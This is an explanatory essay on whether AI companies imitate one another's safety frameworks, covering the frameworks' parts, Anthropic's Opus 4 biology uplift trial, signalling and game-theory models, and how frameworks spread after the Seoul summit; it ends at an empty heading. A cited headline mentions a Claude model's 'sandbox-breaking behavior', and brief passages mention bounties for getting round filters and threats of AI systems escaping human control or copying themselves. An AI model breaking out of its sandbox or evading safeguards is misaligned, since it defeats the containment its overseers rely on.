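# Do Other Companies Copy the Safety Commitments of Leading AI Developers?

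## What is a safety framework, and what counts as copying one?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it tests its models for the ability to cause severe harm, and what it will do if a model has that ability. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and other large developers followed. Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote these rules for themselves, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lists setting an example among the ways the company hopes to make the whole industry safer.

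Whether other companies have followed the example matters because most organisations that build or use AI wrote none of the famous frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve companies with a published framework. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. Many other companies train smaller models, modify models that someone else trained, or build AI into a product. A model that helps someone make a weapon is just as dangerous if it comes from a company with no safety policy.

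### The parts of a framework

Frameworks cover a narrow class of risks. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that brings together the major developers, considers frameworks most useful for harms that are severe and large in scale, that AI makes more likely than existing tools do, that could come about by a credible route, and that might happen too fast to reverse. In practice, frameworks have mostly covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control or automate AI research. Bias and privacy are also serious problems, but companies mostly address them in other policies.

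The work begins with threat models, which describe in detail how a model could contribute to a disaster, including who the attacker is, what they lack, and which of those things the model could supply. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask what AI would add, or from something the model does well and ask who could abuse it. The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. Evaluations then measure how close a model has come to that threshold. The results are of little use unless the testers get as much out of the model as a determined attacker would, so Anthropic, for example, often tests versions that lack the usual refusals and gives them search tools and specialist software.

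A model that reaches the threshold needs protection against theft and misuse. Anyone who steals its weights, the numbers produced in training that make up the model, can run it without any safeguards. The company relies on deployment safeguards, such as refusals, filters, identity checks and monitoring, to protect against misuse by customers.

Someone must then judge whether the protections are good enough, and a strong framework specifies what happens if they are not. It may include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model until the safeguards are ready. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*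 (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its tightened security requirements.

The remaining part of a safety framework is accountability. Under its current policy, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and lets staff report breaches anonymously. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers whether the company followed its own procedures but not whether the outcome was safe.

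### One commitment, from test result to safeguard

Together these parts make an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a well-documented case.

The threshold was whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and use it. Anthropic focused on biology, especially pandemics. In one experiment, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric of the key steps. Average scores were 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a less capable model), and 63%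 for the group with Opus 4. The "uplift", which is each Claude group's score divided by the control group's, was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

Anthropic's analysis had put acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8 or less, and significant additional risk at 5 or more. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, but the company still declined to clear it. The groups were so small, with margins of 13 points either way on both averages, that the gap between 2.53 and 2.8 meant little. Results from other tests were mixed. On one long virology task Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as a sign of real danger. On another it scored 0.72, in a middle range where more testing was needed. Deloitte's biosecurity staff saw substantially more risk at certain steps towards a weapon. But the model beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold for concern of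 27, and every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical error.

Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for any model that the company could not show was sufficiently far below the threshold. Opus 4 was such a model, so Anthropic applied the protections without having shown that the model was dangerous. It described the step as precautionary and kept the option of relaxing the protections if later tests cleared the model.

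The "then" half consisted of measures against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Separate AI filters, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, checked the model's inputs and outputs and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related material. The company also offered rewards to outsiders who found ways round the filters. To protect the weights, it put more than 100 security controls in place. For example, two people had to authorise access, and a cap on outgoing data meant that a file as large as a frontier model could only be smuggled out slowly, which made theft easier to notice. Sonnet 4's lower scores did not trigger the new standard.

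By 2026 much of the doubt had gone, and Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), customers of the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 now encounter a safeguard that blocks most biology research tasks and passes the request to another model, Opus 5. Organisations can apply for access to a less restricted version.

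A rival could quickly copy the wording of this commitment, but the judgement behind it is much harder to reproduce. Because the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4, so the trial could not have reached the upper line of 5 on that measure. Another company that used the same numbers but recruited different participants would in effect be running a different test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that its newest models stay below the next biology threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have crossed it.

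### Who could adopt which part

How much of a safety framework another organisation could use depends on what it does. The leading frontier developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) train models at or near the limit of current capability. Other large developers, including Amazon, Microsoft and South Korea's Naver, also train their own big models. Every part of a framework can apply to all of these companies, though one whose models trail the frontier may not reach a threshold for a long time.

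Startups that train smaller models would struggle to pay for controlled trials and biosecurity consultants. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in-the-blanks template that introduces safety requirements in stages. The startup first runs cheap public benchmarks. It needs to do little more as long as its model stays behind the leading models of a chosen date, scores well below human experts on tests of dangerous skills, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. If the model fails any of these conditions, fuller evaluations, security requirements and halting rules take effect. On a test of laboratory protocols, the template lists scores of 79% for human experts and 57.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o as reference points, but the startup sets its own limit. The template's chosen date is early 2024, so a startup that kept it today would probably trigger the stricter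 requirements with an ordinary model.

Downstream developers build on or modify a model that someone else trained. Many start from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, so the weights they hold are not secret. They do control whether the original safeguards stay in place. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, warns that a system can inherit risks from its underlying model and recommends using the original developer's information as a starting point for managing them. The draft also describes how companies outside this chain can help. Cloud providers can help secure weights, and sites that host models can forbid misuse in their terms of service and monitor for it.

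The last group is deployers, which use an AI system in their own work or offer it to customers. A hospital that deploys a chatbot, for example, has no model weights to protect or training run to halt.

| Part of a framework | Startup training smaller models | Downstream developer | Deployer, such as a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models | For its own models | For whatever its changes add | For its own setting |
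| Thresholds and evaluations | Cheap screening, then full tests if needed | New tests after each major change | Can ask the supplier for results |
| Protection of weights | Applies | Pointless if the weights are public | Usually nothing to protect |
| Deployment safeguards | Apply | Can keep, strengthen or remove them | Access limits, logging, monitoring |
| Conditions for halting | Training and release | Release of the modified model | Switching the product off |
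| Accountability | Applies | Applies | Applies |

It would be unreasonable, then, to fault a hospital for having no safety framework, because these documents aren't meant to address the accidents it has most reason to fear, such as a wrong dose or a leaked patient record. It is fair to ask whether the hospital looked at its supplier's test results, left the supplier's safeguards switched on, and put someone in charge of the system.

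### Three levels of copying

A company that could adopt a framework can copy one to different degrees. It may publish a framework, include the same commitments as the leader (the company that made them first), or change its conduct. A company can easily do some of these without the others. Sociologists call it decoupling, or symbolic adoption, when an organisation publicly adopts a policy but carries on as before. A company may also change its conduct without publishing anything, for example by filtering dangerous biology requests.

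It is easy to check whether a company has published a safety framework, but comparing its commitments with another company's takes closer reading. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has a framework in METR's list, but the risks METR records for it are malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, with no mention of biological weapons. Similar wording can also describe different rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both set a biological threshold at help for people with basic technical training, but OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic measured Opus 4 against those of 2023. Because tools improved in between, the same model would tend to show less uplift against Anthropic's later baseline. Verbs matter too. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which commits it to rather little. The framework being copied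 may also change. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, so a follower can match one of them faithfully and still differ from the current one.

Evidence that a company has copied another's conduct has to come from outside the framework, such as test results in a system card (the report that a developer publishes with a new model), safeguards that independent testers can probe, or a release delayed because the protections weren't ready. The evidence also has to compare what the company did before and after making the commitment, because a company that writes down what it already did hasn't changed its conduct. Vague wording makes such changes harder to establish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of twelve companies' documents, found commitments so vague that it is difficult to determine whether the companies have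 kept them.

Even a match at all three levels would not prove imitation. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 both tightened their safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI may have borrowed that standard from Anthropic, or any careful tester might settle on it when the results are unclear. Companies also draw on common materials. Through the Frontier Model Forum, the major developers share one of the virology tests that Anthropic ran on Opus 4. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a public-domain template that draws mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and secondarily on METR's comparison of existing policies. Two companies that filled it in could publish nearly identical frameworks without having read each other's work.

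Law can have the same effect. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code, and any rival subject to the same rules will cover many of the same topics. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in both California and the EU. A developer that writes a framework only because California requires one may therefore still be following Anthropic indirectly.

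Direct imitation is more plausible if the follower made its commitment after the leader did but before any shared template or law existed, if it named the leader as its model, or if it copied an unusual detail that the risk itself does not require. Revisions are also evidence, especially when a follower rewrites a clause soon after the leader rewrites the same one. Companies can also copy the withdrawal of a promise, so one that drops its pause commitment weeks after a rival does may well be imitating that rival.

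## Why would a company copy another's safety commitments?

A safety framework costs money to write and much more to follow. No law required one when Anthropic published the first, so any company that copied it must have had some other reason to take on the expense. Sociologists and economists worked out the likely reasons decades ago, while studying schools, hospitals and job markets. Those reasons lead to quite different expectations about what a follower will copy and how long it will keep its commitments.

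### Three routes to resemblance

Competition can make organisations in the same field more alike, since those that work badly must improve or fail. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that the state and the professions had become a stronger force for similarity. They described three ways organisations come to resemble one another, which they called coercive, mimetic and normative.

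Coercive pressure comes from the law and from partners an organisation depends on. California and New York have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Mimetic change happens when managers who don't know what works copy an organisation that seems to know. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's, according to Anthropic (2026). Normative change spreads through professions, whose members have similar training and carry the same standards from one employer to the next. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, which would have made little sense unless researchers at both companies broadly agreed on what to look for.

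A company's reason for copying affects what it copies. A company under legal pressure has reason to do what the law requires, but little reason to do more. One that imitates others because it is unsure what to do can copy only what it sees, which is mostly the wording of their commitments. Professional norms could change conduct even at a company that has published nothing, because a biosecurity specialist who moves to a new developer can bring tests from the previous one.

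DiMaggio and Powell also linked resemblance between organizations to ambiguous goals and uncertain technology, both of which are common in frontier AI. After more than two years of practice, Anthropic found its preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. A newcomer has even less experience to draw on, and borrowing a threshold from a respected rival at least gives it something to cite when a regulator asks.

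### Adoption for show

Copying another company's safety commitments may change very little, for reasons given in *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977). An organisation gains legitimacy by adopting the policies, job titles and departments that society considers proper, whether or not the policies work. That legitimacy brings it money and protects it from blame. One of the paper's examples is the No Smoking sign, which a company needs to avoid charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

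Following a policy closely can even cause trouble, because a general rule that looks sensible may fit a particular case badly or slow everyone down. A thorough inspection would put these conflicts on record. The organisation therefore decouples policy from practice by keeping the policy, letting staff do the work as they see fit, and either avoiding inspection or turning it into a ritual. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations across an industry to have similar formal structures but very diverse practices.

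If AI developers behave this way, their frameworks would likely share headings and state their goals vaguely, and the companies would likely be reluctant to let outsiders test whether the safeguards work. The gap between commitments and practice would likely be widest where the product is hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan pointed out that customers can inspect a car, but that it is harder to discredit a high-school graduate through legal action. Buyers of an AI model soon find out whether it writes working code, but they may never learn whether its safeguards would stop a determined bioterrorist, so developers have more room to pretend about safety than about performance.

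Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. People who make a public show of good faith often feel bound by it and work hard privately to make things turn out well. A company might appoint a safety officer to satisfy its investors, and the officer might then take the job seriously.

Companies can also be more rigorous in practice than their public claims suggest. Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American AI startups for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*. Many used "AI" as a vague selling word for investors and clients who could not judge the technology, but some of the same people insisted on careful data selection and validation inside the company. When two of them tried to sell the scientific merits of their work, investors dismissed it as "science projects" or "high school projects". The sample was small, and the interviews were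 about claims made for the technology, with little about safety frameworks. Still, a startup whose funders can't recognise rigour has little financial reason to show it, and the same could well be true of safety.

### Commitments that prove something

People who cannot judge quality directly can sometimes infer it from what a seller is willing to spend money or effort on. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models this for employers, who cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be. If productive people can earn a degree with less effort than others, they may find it worth getting while the others do not. The employer then learns something about an applicant's productivity from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

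The same reasoning applies to a safety framework. Suppose buyers' trust is worth 2 to a developer, in arbitrary units. An audited framework costs a careful firm 1, because the firm already has most of the safeguards the auditor will look for. A careless firm would have to build them, at a cost of 4. A framework that is only text costs either firm 0.1.

| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
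| Audited framework | 2 − 1 = 1, so it adopts | 2 − 4 = −2, so it declines |
| Text-only framework | 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, so it adopts | 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, so it adopts |

Buyers who see an audited framework can conclude that the firm is careful. They learn nothing from a text-only framework, since both firms have one, so they should give firms less credit for it. Firms may keep publishing text-only frameworks anyway. Even if the trust one earns falls from 2 to 0.5, that is still more than the 0.1 the firm spends on it, and a firm without one would look worse than its rivals. Text-only frameworks can therefore become universal even though buyers can't use them to tell which companies are safe.

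The audit separates the two firms only while trust is worth between 1 and 4. If a large government contract raised the value of trust to 5, the careless firm would gain 1 by passing the audit, and buyers could no longer tell the firms apart. The audit would still make the careless firm safer, whatever its motives, if passing required real safeguards, but not if good paperwork were enough. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal stands for.

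*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the concept of costly signals to AI policy. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action that brings the sender a political, reputational or monetary loss if the sender fails to follow through. It distinguishes four types, which differ in when the sender bears the loss.

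| Type of signal | When the sender pays | CSET's example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to offset the cost later | Investment in more interpretable models |

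A published framework mostly works by tying the company's hands, so its force depends on how much breaking the promise would hurt the company, and small penalties may do nothing. The political scientist Kai Quek, who devised the installment and reducible types, tested all four signals in experiments. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) reports that each could make a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. Quek was studying relations between states, so the result is only suggestive for companies.

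CSET also examined two signals that AI companies sent around the launch of their language models. OpenAI published a detailed system card with GPT-4. Researchers welcomed it, but it did less to convince people that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had set off a rush. Google, for example, created a "green lane" to speed up its internal product reviews. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a comparable product. CSET counted the lost revenue as an installment cost and judged that it made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible. Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was not promoting her own company. But Anthropic's competitors hurried while it waited, so other companies do not necessarily copy a signal they could find credible.

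Anthropic made a similar choice in April 2026. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected technology partners, because it considered the model's cyber capabilities too dangerous for broad release. Outsiders can check that a model is not on general sale, so withholding one is harder to fake than a promise about the future. It is less clear how much revenue Anthropic gave up, since some of the partners might have been its best customers anyway.

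A promise can lose credibility over time even if breaking it carries a penalty. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives two reasons in its study of how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The gains from breaking a promise may grow until they exceed the penalty, and the aims of whoever made it may change. Both problems also apply to companies. A developer that keeps its word today to avoid embarrassment may care less about embarrassment once its next model could capture a whole market. New executives or shareholders may also care less about a promise that the founders made. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock-market listings.

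### Two firms, strict or lax

A company that believes its rival's promise may still prefer not to match it. A game with two firms, each choosing strict or lax safeguards, shows why. If both are strict, each earns 3, because customers trust the industry and neither firm loses business by taking care. If both are lax, each earns 1. A firm that is strict alone earns 0, since it bears the cost and delay while its rival takes the customers. The outcome depends on how much a firm earns by being lax while its rival is strict, a payoff called the temptation.

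| The firm's choice | If the rival is strict | If the rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 0 |
| Lax, with a temptation of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Lax, with a temptation of 4 | 4 | 1 |

With a temptation of 2, each firm does best by matching the other. If its rival is strict, a firm earns 3 by being strict and 2 by being lax. If its rival is lax, it earns 0 by being strict and 1 by being lax. Both firms can therefore get stuck being lax and earning 1 each, even though both would prefer 3, because a firm that becomes strict alone drops to 0. If a firm thinks its rival will be strict with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from being strict and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from being lax. It should therefore choose strict safeguards when *p* is above one half.

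A leader can end the deadlock by going first if the follower believes it. The follower then earns more by matching, and the leader risks little because it can foresee this. This reasoning underlies the "race to the top", the hope that one company's higher standard will lead rivals to raise theirs. Anthropic gives that hope as one of its reasons for publishing a framework. Rivals, like buyers, need credible signals, because the follower has no reason to revise *p* if the leader's framework is only text.

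Raising the temptation to 4 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had been strict. Against a strict rival, a firm now earns 4 by being lax and 3 by being strict. Against a lax rival, it earns 1 by being lax and 0 by being strict. Being lax is better by 1 in both cases, so a firm's beliefs about its rival no longer affect its choice. Setting an example cannot help in this game, because a leader who adopts strict safeguards first gets 0 while the follower stays lax and gets 4.

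Changing the payoffs can lead a company to choose strict safeguards. A fine of more than 1 for lax safeguards would make strictness the better choice in every case, and so would an equally large loss of customers or staff. Staff may already exert some of this pressure. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued to Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused some of its work in August 2026.

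Two firms that expect to compete for years can also escape this dilemma if each stays strict for as long as the other does. A firm that cheats earns 4 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 3 every round. With these numbers, cheating leaves a firm worse off if it values the next round at more than a third of the present one. A competitor clause, which lets a company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones, could serve as the threat that keeps both firms strict. This would work only if the firms could detect cheating and neither expected to gain so much in one round that later rounds stopped mattering.

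If the temptation is mild, followers should match even the expensive parts of a credible framework, and leaders should have no reason to withdraw those parts while the followers keep up. If a leader became lax, its followers would too. If the temptation is strong, followers should copy the parts that cost little and omit the promises that would lose them business. Leaders should then make only the promises they can afford to keep even if no other company does, and ask governments to bind everyone else.

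Both situations can exist at once because some safeguards cost much more than others. Anthropic found that it could afford its protections against chemical and biological misuse without help, and it reports that some other companies have introduced similar filters. For the more demanding safeguards, it has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. This is roughly what we would expect if the temptation grows with the cost of the safeguard.

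It is hard to tell from a single decision which game companies are playing. OpenAI paused some work over the dangers of its Astra model days after Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. The difference could reflect a strong temptation to press on while a rival slows down, but Anthropic maintained that it was already being strict by other means, and both companies had signed a joint letter on "pacing" the frontier. Freedman told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. A company that cannot verify its own safeguards will also struggle to convince a rival that it has them.

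### Standards as a burden on competitors

A less generous explanation is that leaders promote safety standards because smaller competitors cannot afford them. A testing programme that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $10 billion, and all of it at a startup with sales of $10 million. Meyer and Rowan observed that powerful organisations try to build their own procedures into society's rules, so that rivals must compete on those terms. Carmakers, for example, try to influence the legal standards for cars. In AI, critics such as the Trump administration adviser David Sacks have warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies.

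If this explanation is right, leaders can be expected to prefer binding law to voluntary imitation. They would favour requirements with high fixed costs, oppose exemptions for small developers, and press for restrictions on business models they don't depend on. They would lose interest in rules that mainly constrain their own work. Smaller companies would adopt the standards late, when a regulator or a large customer requires them to. A leader that sincerely wanted a race to the top would instead try to make imitation less expensive by publishing its testing methods and supporting simpler rules for small companies.

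Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies, otherwise fierce competitors, were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Both sell closed models, so they stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that once developers release a model's weights, they can no longer revoke access or update the safeguards, which is true regardless of who profits from the argument. When the safety argument and commercial interest both favour the same rule, a company's support for it is weak evidence of its motives.

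The companies' positions on state laws are more informative. OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a frontier safety bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. A company that mainly wanted to burden its competitors would have had less reason to resist strict rules, unless it expected them to hurt its own business more. OpenAI's choices fit better with a desire to head off tighter regulation, a motive that economists have proposed for firms that do more than environmental law requires.

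Anthropic's choice is harder to interpret. A leader facing a strong temptation in the two-firm game would want the law to bind its rival, but so would a leader that hoped to shut smaller companies out. A sincere leader could accept an exemption for startups whose models are far from dangerous, while one that wanted to keep those startups out of the market would have strong reason to oppose it.

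## How did frameworks spread among the large developers?

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. On 26 September METR, then called ARC Evals, published the first full public explanation of what such a policy should contain and why developers should adopt one. Eleven more companies have published frameworks since then. Anthropic had hoped for this and takes some of the credit, but companies also faced pressure to adopt frameworks from METR, the British government and an international summit.

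### METR's idea and Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published its policy first, but METR has the stronger claim to the idea. METR had already been consulting several parties about such policies, and Anthropic wrote in a later version of its policy that it had designed the document in the spirit of METR's framework. METR credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and design.

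METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) already contained the main parts of today's frameworks, from capability thresholds to accountability. METR meant the proposal to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to those who thought it was too early to worry. Both groups could accept a pause that took effect only if tests found dangerous capabilities. That probably helped the idea spread, because a company that doubted the danger could sign up and expect little burden for some time.

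METR also recognized that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested that a policy could let a developer continue in that situation if it had tried everything else and had told its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. The original proposal therefore contained a forerunner of the competitor clause, with much stricter conditions.

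METR thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would have a "reasonably strong" policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, and regulators could eventually draw on whatever had worked. METR did not expect voluntary commitments alone to contain the risks.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an October 2023 statement for the British government, Anthropic also said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies and hoped for a "race to the top". A developer that cannot train its next model until it has the right safeguards has a commercial reason to build them, so competition would push companies to solve safety problems. By May 2025, Anthropic was calling its policy a "prototype" for other companies and wanted its approach to be "exportable".

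### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's claim that both followed its example "within a few months" is accurate for OpenAI but somewhat understates how long Google DeepMind took.

OpenAI already had some of the procedures that a framework sets out. In a statement of 26 October 2023, OpenAI (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with its partner Microsoft. Either company needed the board's approval to deploy a model above a certain capability threshold. The first such model was GPT-4, which came out six months before Anthropic's policy. Frameworks also cover decisions about whether to train a model, which the board did not make.

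The same month, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a new team to test for catastrophic risks and write a policy on them, about five weeks after Anthropic had published. Agreeing on a new team and finding someone to lead it usually takes longer than that, so OpenAI may well have started before it saw Anthropic's document. It had also joined other developers in making voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023.

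OpenAI knew about the idea by October, because it had explained by then why it preferred the name "Preparedness Framework" to "Responsible Scaling Policy". It argued that a model can become much more capable without becoming much larger, for instance through better algorithms. METR and Anthropic had both defined "scaling" broadly enough to include such gains, so the disagreement was mostly about the name.

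OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) could be read as crediting either Anthropic or METR as the source. It recognised other organisations for "publishing Responsible Scaling Policies" and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar. Anthropic was the company that had published one, but OpenAI linked the phrase to METR's page. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) again traced the proposal to METR and did not name Anthropic alongside it.

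OpenAI's vocabulary also suggests METR's influence. In its September post, METR used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. A month later, OpenAI used the same term and abbreviation in listing the risks its new team would track. OpenAI could have worried about self-copying software without METR's influence, but it is unlikely to have chosen the same phrase independently. The Alignment Research Center, METR's parent organisation, had also tested early versions of GPT-4 for this ability before OpenAI released the model.

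The design of OpenAI's framework owes less to Anthropic. Anthropic gave each model a single safety level, on a scale loosely based on the U.S. government's biosafety levels for laboratories. OpenAI scored models separately on cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy, from "low" to "critical". It would deploy a model only if every score was "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and would develop it further only if every score was "high" or below. Both frameworks share the core of METR's proposal, which is that a model's danger should determine what safeguards it needs and when the developer should stop.

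Google DeepMind was more open about its sources. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* cites METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and a British government paper together. In the February 2025 version, the company kept all four and added the Frontier Model Forum. These citations show that Google DeepMind knew Anthropic's policy, but it cited the policy as just one source among several.

### The British request

The British paper came out of preparations for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In September, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. The request covered nine areas, starting with "responsible capability scaling", according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* explained that this meant a developer would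 state in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify, and at what level of danger it would slow down or pause. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all replied.

Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records a minister telling Parliament that the government had secured the publication of the main companies' policies, "ensuring transparency and a race to the top". Anthropic had already said it hoped its own policy would create a "race to the top".

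The request and Anthropic's example did not immediately lead every large developer to publish a detailed framework. When Amazon, Meta and Microsoft described their safety practices to the British government in October 2023, they could already read Anthropic's policy, METR's proposal and the government's own outline. But METR found in August 2024 that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed frameworks before that year's summit in Seoul. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in early 2025, when a deadline fell due.

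### Seoul, Paris and the count

That deadline came from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) groups the promises under three outcomes. Companies were to manage the risks of frontier AI effectively, be accountable for doing so, and be open with outsiders, including governments, about their approach.

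The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how they would keep a model below those thresholds. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not do so. They also promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

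Sixteen companies signed at first: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the coding startup Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

The commitments required little new from the three companies that already had frameworks. On the day they were announced, OpenAI said they aligned with steps it had already taken. Google DeepMind had published its framework only four days earlier, and Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* noted that the company would discuss it in Seoul. The summit probably influenced when the company published the framework, but work on it must have begun well before.

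For most of the others, the timing suggests that the deadline mattered a great deal. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. If the total was twelve, at most five frameworks existed when the year began: the three early ones and those of Naver and Magic. METR already counted twelve in March 2025, so seven companies (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI) published theirs within about three months, on either side of the Paris summit.

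The total has barely changed since. METR still listed twelve companies in December 2025, and GovAI counted Anthropic and eleven others in early 2026. All twelve have signed the Seoul commitments, but some other signatories have published nothing that METR counts. METR leaves out IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Including them would bring the total to fourteen, which might explain why the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* refers to "more than a dozen" firms. Counting only companies whose frameworks set capability thresholds would reduce the total to nine, according to METR's findings.

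Counting companies makes more sense than counting documents, because Anthropic and OpenAI each now have a separate framework for meeting their legal duties. New companies on the list will also be weaker evidence of copying than earlier ones, because California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework.

Magic is an exception to the pattern. It published its policy in 2024 but did not sign the Seoul commitments until February 2025, so it was not meeting a promise made at the summit. It was not among the companies that replied to the British request either. Its policy covers autonomous replication and adaptation and uses METR's term for it, so Magic may well have adopted a policy because others had shown how.

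### What the wording reveals

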